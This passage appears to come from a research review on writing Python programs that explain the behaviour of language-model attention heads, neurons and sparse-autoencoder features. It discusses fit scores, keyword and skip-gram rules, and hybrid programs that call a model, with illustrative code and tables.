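Damage means the rise in the average of −log p. Suppose, with invented figures, that zeroing a head raises this average by 0.10, replacing the head with its best constant map raises it by 0.03, and replacing it with the program raises it by 0.02. The program avoids 80 percent of the damage from zeroing, but only 33 percent of the damage from the constant map. The second figure is more informative because no map that ignores the text does better than the best constant map, so a program that beats it on new text must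 have captured something about how the head responds to the text.

For an idle head, both damages are close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise, which is another reason to leave such heads out. Removing heads one at a time isn't enough to identify idle heads, because when two heads do the same job, removing either one may do no harm. Researchers should also remove heads in groups, and the size of each head's output could help them choose the groups.

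The choice of text affects this test, as it does the fit scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for idle heads in a version of OLMo-2 by measuring attention to the first token, with thresholds set so that 15 percent of heads counted as idle on each benchmark. On MMLU, these heads were mostly in later layers and included more than 60 percent of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including more than half of those in layer 3. The test should therefore include ordinary prose, computer code and mathematics problems that the model has to work through.

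The apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues described would make a good first case, because programs with and without the apostrophe rule would have nearly the same IoU on most text. If the rule matters to the model, replacing the head with each program should produce clearly different results on text full of apostrophes.

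## Which features code describes and which it misses

Hayes and colleagues' programs fit many attention heads well but left a substantial share of them below an IoU of 0.60. No comparable figure exists for neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, since it seems nobody has published a study in which a language model writes Python classifiers for them and researchers score the code on held-out text. The evidence about which of these components code could describe is therefore indirect. It comes from rules derived from a model's weights, a structured language for describing features, and tests of whether a few tokens are enough to activate a feature.

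### What a program would need

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and designed a small language to describe them. A "symbol" matches an exact string, such as "color". A "lexeme" also matches the word's other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring". A "field" matches anything in a category, so the field of colours includes "red" and "blue". A "context" limits any of these to a topic. The field of colours, limited to politics, would match "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple".

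These levels correspond roughly to what a Python program would need to detect a feature. Matching a symbol takes a string comparison, and matching a lexeme takes a language library such as spaCy. For a field, a short list may be enough if the category is closed, like the months, but an open category requires knowledge of the world. Recognizing a context requires a judgement about the surrounding text. Attention heads often depend on position as well, which is the easiest of these to code.

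| What the component depends on | Example | What the program needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Tokens ending in "u" | A string comparison | Capitals, spaces, split words |
| Position | The previous token | An index | Exceptions to the rule |
| Grammar | The verb of a direct object | A parser | The parser's own mistakes |
| World knowledge | Canadian cities | A list or database | Missing or ambiguous names |
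| Meaning in context | Sarcasm | A judgement about the passage | Almost everywhere |

Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Features in early layers more often had single-part descriptions, while those in later layers needed more parts and fields. This suggests code should work better for early layers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from ten strongly activating examples, and it may sometimes have named a category where a string would have been enough.

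The descriptions scored about as well as prose and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two prose methods. However, GPT-4o-mini judged which texts matched by reading the descriptions, and nobody ran them as code, so the meaning of every field depended on how the model interpreted it. The language doesn't specify whether the symbol "fruit" matches "Fruit", which a program would have to decide.

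Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used rules as predictors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in the smallest GPT-2 and derived rules for 100 features per head from the model's weights. Most of the rules are skip-grams, in which a feature is active on one token if another token came earlier. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "then" after an "If".

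About 100 skip-grams reportedly describe a majority of features well, although the fit gets worse in later layers even with more rules. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest contexts with 100 random contexts where the feature was inactive. It therefore included no weak activations and probably few near misses. A hundred rules is also a long program. The rules refer directly to tokens only in the first layer. In later layers, each rule refers to one feature active at the current position and another active earlier, and those two features still need to be explained.

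Some features also need a rule about what is absent. One is active on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. In Python, this might look as follows:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    result = []
    for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
        before = tokens[:i]
        web_address = token == "com" and "://" in before
        result.append(1 if web_address and "twitter" not in before else 0)
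    return result
```

This illustrative code simplifies the feature, because "twitter" may weaken it without switching it off. Another feature becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated, which a program can easily capture by counting words. Discovering such rules is harder. An explainer given only the strongest examples will rarely get one that contains "twitter", so it has no evidence of an exception.

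It's unclear how common these exceptions are. In different places, the paper gives the share of features with a suppressing token as over a quarter, over a third, and a majority. Of the texts that matched a skip-gram, 5 to 25 percent also contained the suppressing token.

### "Can't" against road transport

SAGE's feature for the ending of "can't" needs only a check of two neighbouring tokens. Suppose instead that a feature responds to road transport, like one of the word functions in FIND, and that an explainer writes a list of keywords:

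```python
ROAD = {"car", "bus", "lorry", "coach", "traffic"}

def predict(tokens):
    return [1 if t.strip().lower() in ROAD else 0 for t in tokens]
```

These invented sentences show how it would do if the feature followed the meaning:

| Sentence | Program finds a match? | About road transport? |
|---|---|---|
| The coach left Leeds at noon | Yes | Yes |
| The coach shouted at her goalkeeper | Yes | No |
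| Network traffic doubled overnight | Yes | No |
| He thumbed a lift to Leeds | No | Yes |

The explainer can add "lift" to fix the last sentence, but the program will then also match "the lift to the fourth floor". The usual score encourages such additions. F1 can also be written as twice the number of correct positive predictions, divided by the number of positive predictions plus the number of tokens on which the feature is active. If a new word occurs m times and is right in a share q of them, it adds 2qm to the top of this fraction and m to the bottom. So

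adding the word raises F1 whenever q > F1 / 2

When a program's F1 is 0.60, adding a word that is right only 31 percent of the time improves the score. An explainer that revises its program to raise F1 will therefore add words that are usually wrong.

Code also has trouble with features that respond more strongly to some members of a category than to others. FIND's road transport function responded only about half as strongly to "scooter" as to "car". A program can store a number for each word, but it then becomes a lookup table and can't predict responses to words that aren't in the table. A prose explanation doesn't give a number for "scooter", but a simulator using it might predict a weaker response than for "car".

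Sarcasm is harder still to describe in code, because there may be no specific word for a program to look for. Only the earlier text shows whether "Lovely weather" refers to a sunny day or, sarcastically, to a storm. A program could look for stock phrases such as "yeah, right", but it would miss most sarcasm and match some sincere agreement.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of how well keyword programs capture meaning in general. In *The ALCHEmist*, they had language models write ten Python programs for each of several text-labelling tasks, combined the programs' votes into labels, and trained a small network on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on labels that GPT-3.5 gave to each text directly. The table shows F1 for text-message spam and accuracy for the other tasks.

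| Task | Network, GPT-3.5's direct labels | Network, GPT-3.5's programs | Network, GPT-4's programs | GPT-4's programs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Spam in text messages | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

GPT-3.5's programs were good enough for spam, which often contains telltale strings, but did badly on Yelp reviews. GPT-4's programs nearly closed that gap. Whether code can capture a feature therefore depends partly on which model writes it, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

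The last column is the relevant one because an executable explanation has to predict without a network trained on its output. On text messages, most of the apparent success came from the network. Reviews are also an easier test of meaning than feature activations. A review gets a single label, so a program can misjudge some of its many positive and negative words and still get the label right, whereas it has to predict a feature's activation at every token.

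### Labels that overstate meaning

Some features that sound as if they depend on meaning actually depend on strings. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that Delphi explained as detecting "short substrings". The real pattern was tokens ending in "u", which one line of Python can check. Delphi also made the opposite mistake, attributing another feature to the word "on" when the feature responded to nouns connected with television.

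A label can also be broader than what activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain a feature from its direction in the subject model's internal state. The training favoured explanations that led another model to write sentences that activated the feature. One feature in Gemma-2-9B had the Neuronpedia label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but its activation was 0 on a sentence about a web page button written from that label.

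The new explanation named the programming language Dart and parts of its core library, and a sentence written from it gave an activation of 135.54. That sentence mentions "flutter", "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future", so it doesn't show which of them caused the activation. Removing them one at a time would show this, and a single string might be responsible.

Part of the vagueness came from the explainer, the model that wrote the labels. In one of the two Gemma-2-9B layers that He and colleagues tested, generative accuracy was 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. It was 39 percent for labels by GPT-5 and 46 percent for those by the newly trained explainer. As with SAGE, this measure doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow.

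The largest set of counts comes from the 2026 study of "reasoning" features by Ma and colleagues. Other researchers had identified such features by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. Ma and colleagues followed the same method, taking the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary web text and measured the change:

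d = (mean activation with the tokens − mean activation without them) / pooled standard deviation

The paper's main results cover 14 combinations, or 1,400 features if those that appear under both datasets are counted twice. Adding up its counts gives these totals:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Features | Range per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 (44%) | 23–66 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 (12%) | 6–16 |
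| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 (18%) | 14–25 |
| Negligible | 364 (26%) | 10–55 |

The paper's headline figure is that 45 to 90 percent of features respond to inserted tokens, but this includes small effects. The counts are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result. The 44 percent of features with a large effect are more reliable evidence that strings matter.

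Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the features that had shown a negligible effect. For each one, it looked for ordinary text that activated the feature and for paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. One of the ordinary texts began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". None of the 248 features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, so a feature could track reasoning most of the time and still fail. But many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", so they are much closer to detecting a list of phrases than to detecting reasoning.

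Ma and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be biased towards such features. Its training penalises activity, and representing a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait", incurs little penalty. Reasoning that takes a different form in each text would need small amounts of activity in many features, and the penalty tends to remove this activity. They prove this for a simplified model. If it holds in practice, sparse-autoencoder features may be easier to describe in code than the subject model's computations.

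None of this shows that a short program would predict these features well. Inserting "wait" may raise a feature's activation, but not to the level it reaches in real reasoning, and the feature may have other triggers. To find out, researchers would have to turn each feature's strongest tokens into a program and measure the program's precision and recall on new text.

### Features that do follow meaning

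Code could describe only part of what activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to descriptions of it, and to pictures of it. A program could list the bridge's name in every language, but not every way of describing it.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* suggests that such behaviour is uncommon among interpretable features. For each feature in a large autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating snippets and wrote ten similar texts. Of the 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 94 percent were active on more than half of their new texts. Of the other 82, 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. These counts contradict Parkhamchuk and Payne, who cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

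However, a new text can be similar because it repeats the same word. In the study's illustration, the feature responds to watermelons and every generated text contains "watermelon", so a program that only checks for that word would pass the test. A test of meaning would need texts that describe watermelons without using the word, such as "a big green fruit with red flesh and black seeds". If the feature were still active on these, a keyword program would be the wrong description. The researchers also left out features that were often inactive on shortened snippets, which they acknowledge may favour simple features.

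### Neurons with several triggers

A further problem is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses language-model agents to separate these triggers. One agent lists everything that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly might have in common, another splits the list into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A fourth then refines an explanation for each group, using the explanation's score.

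Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, compared with only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts also depend on the method. Requiring the first agent to keep every plausible cue could make them too high, while using only strong examples could make them too low. The final explanations reached average correlations between 0.39 and 0.66, so they leave much of the activity unexplained.

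Having several triggers isn't in itself a problem for code. A program can contain one function per trigger and return the largest of their predictions:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    predictions = [rule(tokens) for rule in RULES]
    return [max(values) for values in zip(*predictions)]
```

Researchers can then test and repair each rule separately. But a program can cover all of a neuron's triggers only if every one of them is codable. If each trigger had a 60 percent chance of being codable, independently of the others, programs could do this for 36 percent of neurons with two triggers but only 8 percent of those with five. For the rest, they would predict only some of the activity.

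Descriptions can also become lists that explain little, even if they predict a feature fairly well. When Boggust and colleagues applied their language to features with many triggers, some descriptions were strings of alternatives such as "by", "(", "last" and "then".

### Calling a model for one condition

If most of a rule is codable and one condition isn't, the program can call a learned model for that condition. For the road transport feature, this might look as follows:

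```python
CLEAR = {"car", "bus", "lorry", "motorway"}
AMBIGUOUS = {"coach", "traffic", "lift", "drive"}
QUESTION = "Does the last word refer to road transport?"

def predict(tokens):
    result = []
    for i, token in enumerate(tokens):
        word = token.strip().lower()
        if word in CLEAR:
            result.append(1)
        elif word in AMBIGUOUS:
            result.append(judge(QUESTION, tokens[:i + 1]))
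        else:
            result.append(0)
    return result
```

Here `judge` sends the question and the text so far to a language model and returns 1 or 0. It leaves out later tokens because a subject model that reads from left to right couldn't have used them. If 5 of 1,000 tokens are ambiguous words, the program makes five calls, and a researcher can check all five answers by hand. With a prose explanation, the simulator has to judge every token. An embedding model could give graded predictions by replacing the question with a similarity score, but someone would have to choose the reference phrase and the scale.

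FIND's word functions are hybrids of this kind, but they are the things to be explained rather than the explanations. Hybrids seem to be untested as explanations of real components, but they have been tested on other tasks. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 turn written policies into Python programs that use a small model to answer narrow questions. Under one policy, a support assistant should escalate when a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. The model can judge whether a message repeats a request, and the code can count how many times the customer has raised it.

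When GPT-5.4-nano judged each policy in a single step, it scored between 0.38 and 0.60 on the four tasks. The programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 when the same model answered only the narrow questions. Each verdict also comes with a record of the questions, texts and answers, which shows where a mistake arose.

The answers still depend on the model that gives them. Mazza and Levi ran the same programs with five other models, and accuracy on the escalation task ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. As with the simulator problem, a score of 0.72 could mean that the program is wrong or that the model misread a question. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) formally distinguishes what a program returns with its actual networks from what it would return if they were always right. For road transport, the error-free result isn't fully defined either, because people may disagree about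 whether a scooter counts.

Hybrids may at least give more consistent answers. On a task that involved matching a user's message to items on a screen, two of the open models running the programs changed their answers on 5 to 7 percent of cases over five runs. GPT-5.5 changed its answers on 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 percent when they judged the whole task at once. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini used extended reasoning and the others didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

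Some of SCOPE's method would carry over to features. It generates new examples on which the program is likely to fail, and leaving these out lowered accuracy by about 0.04 to 0.06 on three of the four tasks. Researchers could label such examples with a feature's real activation, whereas Mazza and Levi had to trust Claude's reading of the policy. But Mazza and Levi allowed a revision only if the written policy supported it, which helps to prevent patching for individual examples. Features have no such document to check revisions against.

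Huang, Cao and colleagues tested a hybrid on images. The task was to tell land birds from water birds even when the background was misleading. Programs that worked directly on pixels could end up comparing the amounts of green and blue. Claude 3's pixel programs were right 78 percent of the time overall but only 2 percent on the worst combination of bird and background.

The hybrid version used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score each picture for phrases about the bird's feet, and the code then compared the scores. With the larger CLIP model and GPT-4o's code, accuracy was 80 percent overall and 47 percent on the worst combination. When CLIP classified the pictures directly, accuracy was 90 percent overall and 34 percent on the worst combination. The code made the classifier less dependent on the background but lowered its overall accuracy.

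A hybrid is useful only if the code computes part of the answer. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) warns that neural modules bring black boxes back into a program, and in the extreme case the whole program is one call to a model. This happened in SCOPE for one task, where the search settled on a single question when a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the questions. That is fine for classifying policies, but a feature explanation like `return judge("Is this sarcastic?", tokens)` is a prose explanation written in Python.

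Researchers could check for this by replacing the model's answers with a constant. If the score barely changes, the program doesn't need the model. They could also remove the code around the question and ask the model the question at every token. If that barely changes the score, the code adds little to the explanation, though it may still reduce the number of model calls. Running the program with a second model, and with people's answers on a small sample, would show how much of the remaining error comes from how the model interprets the question.
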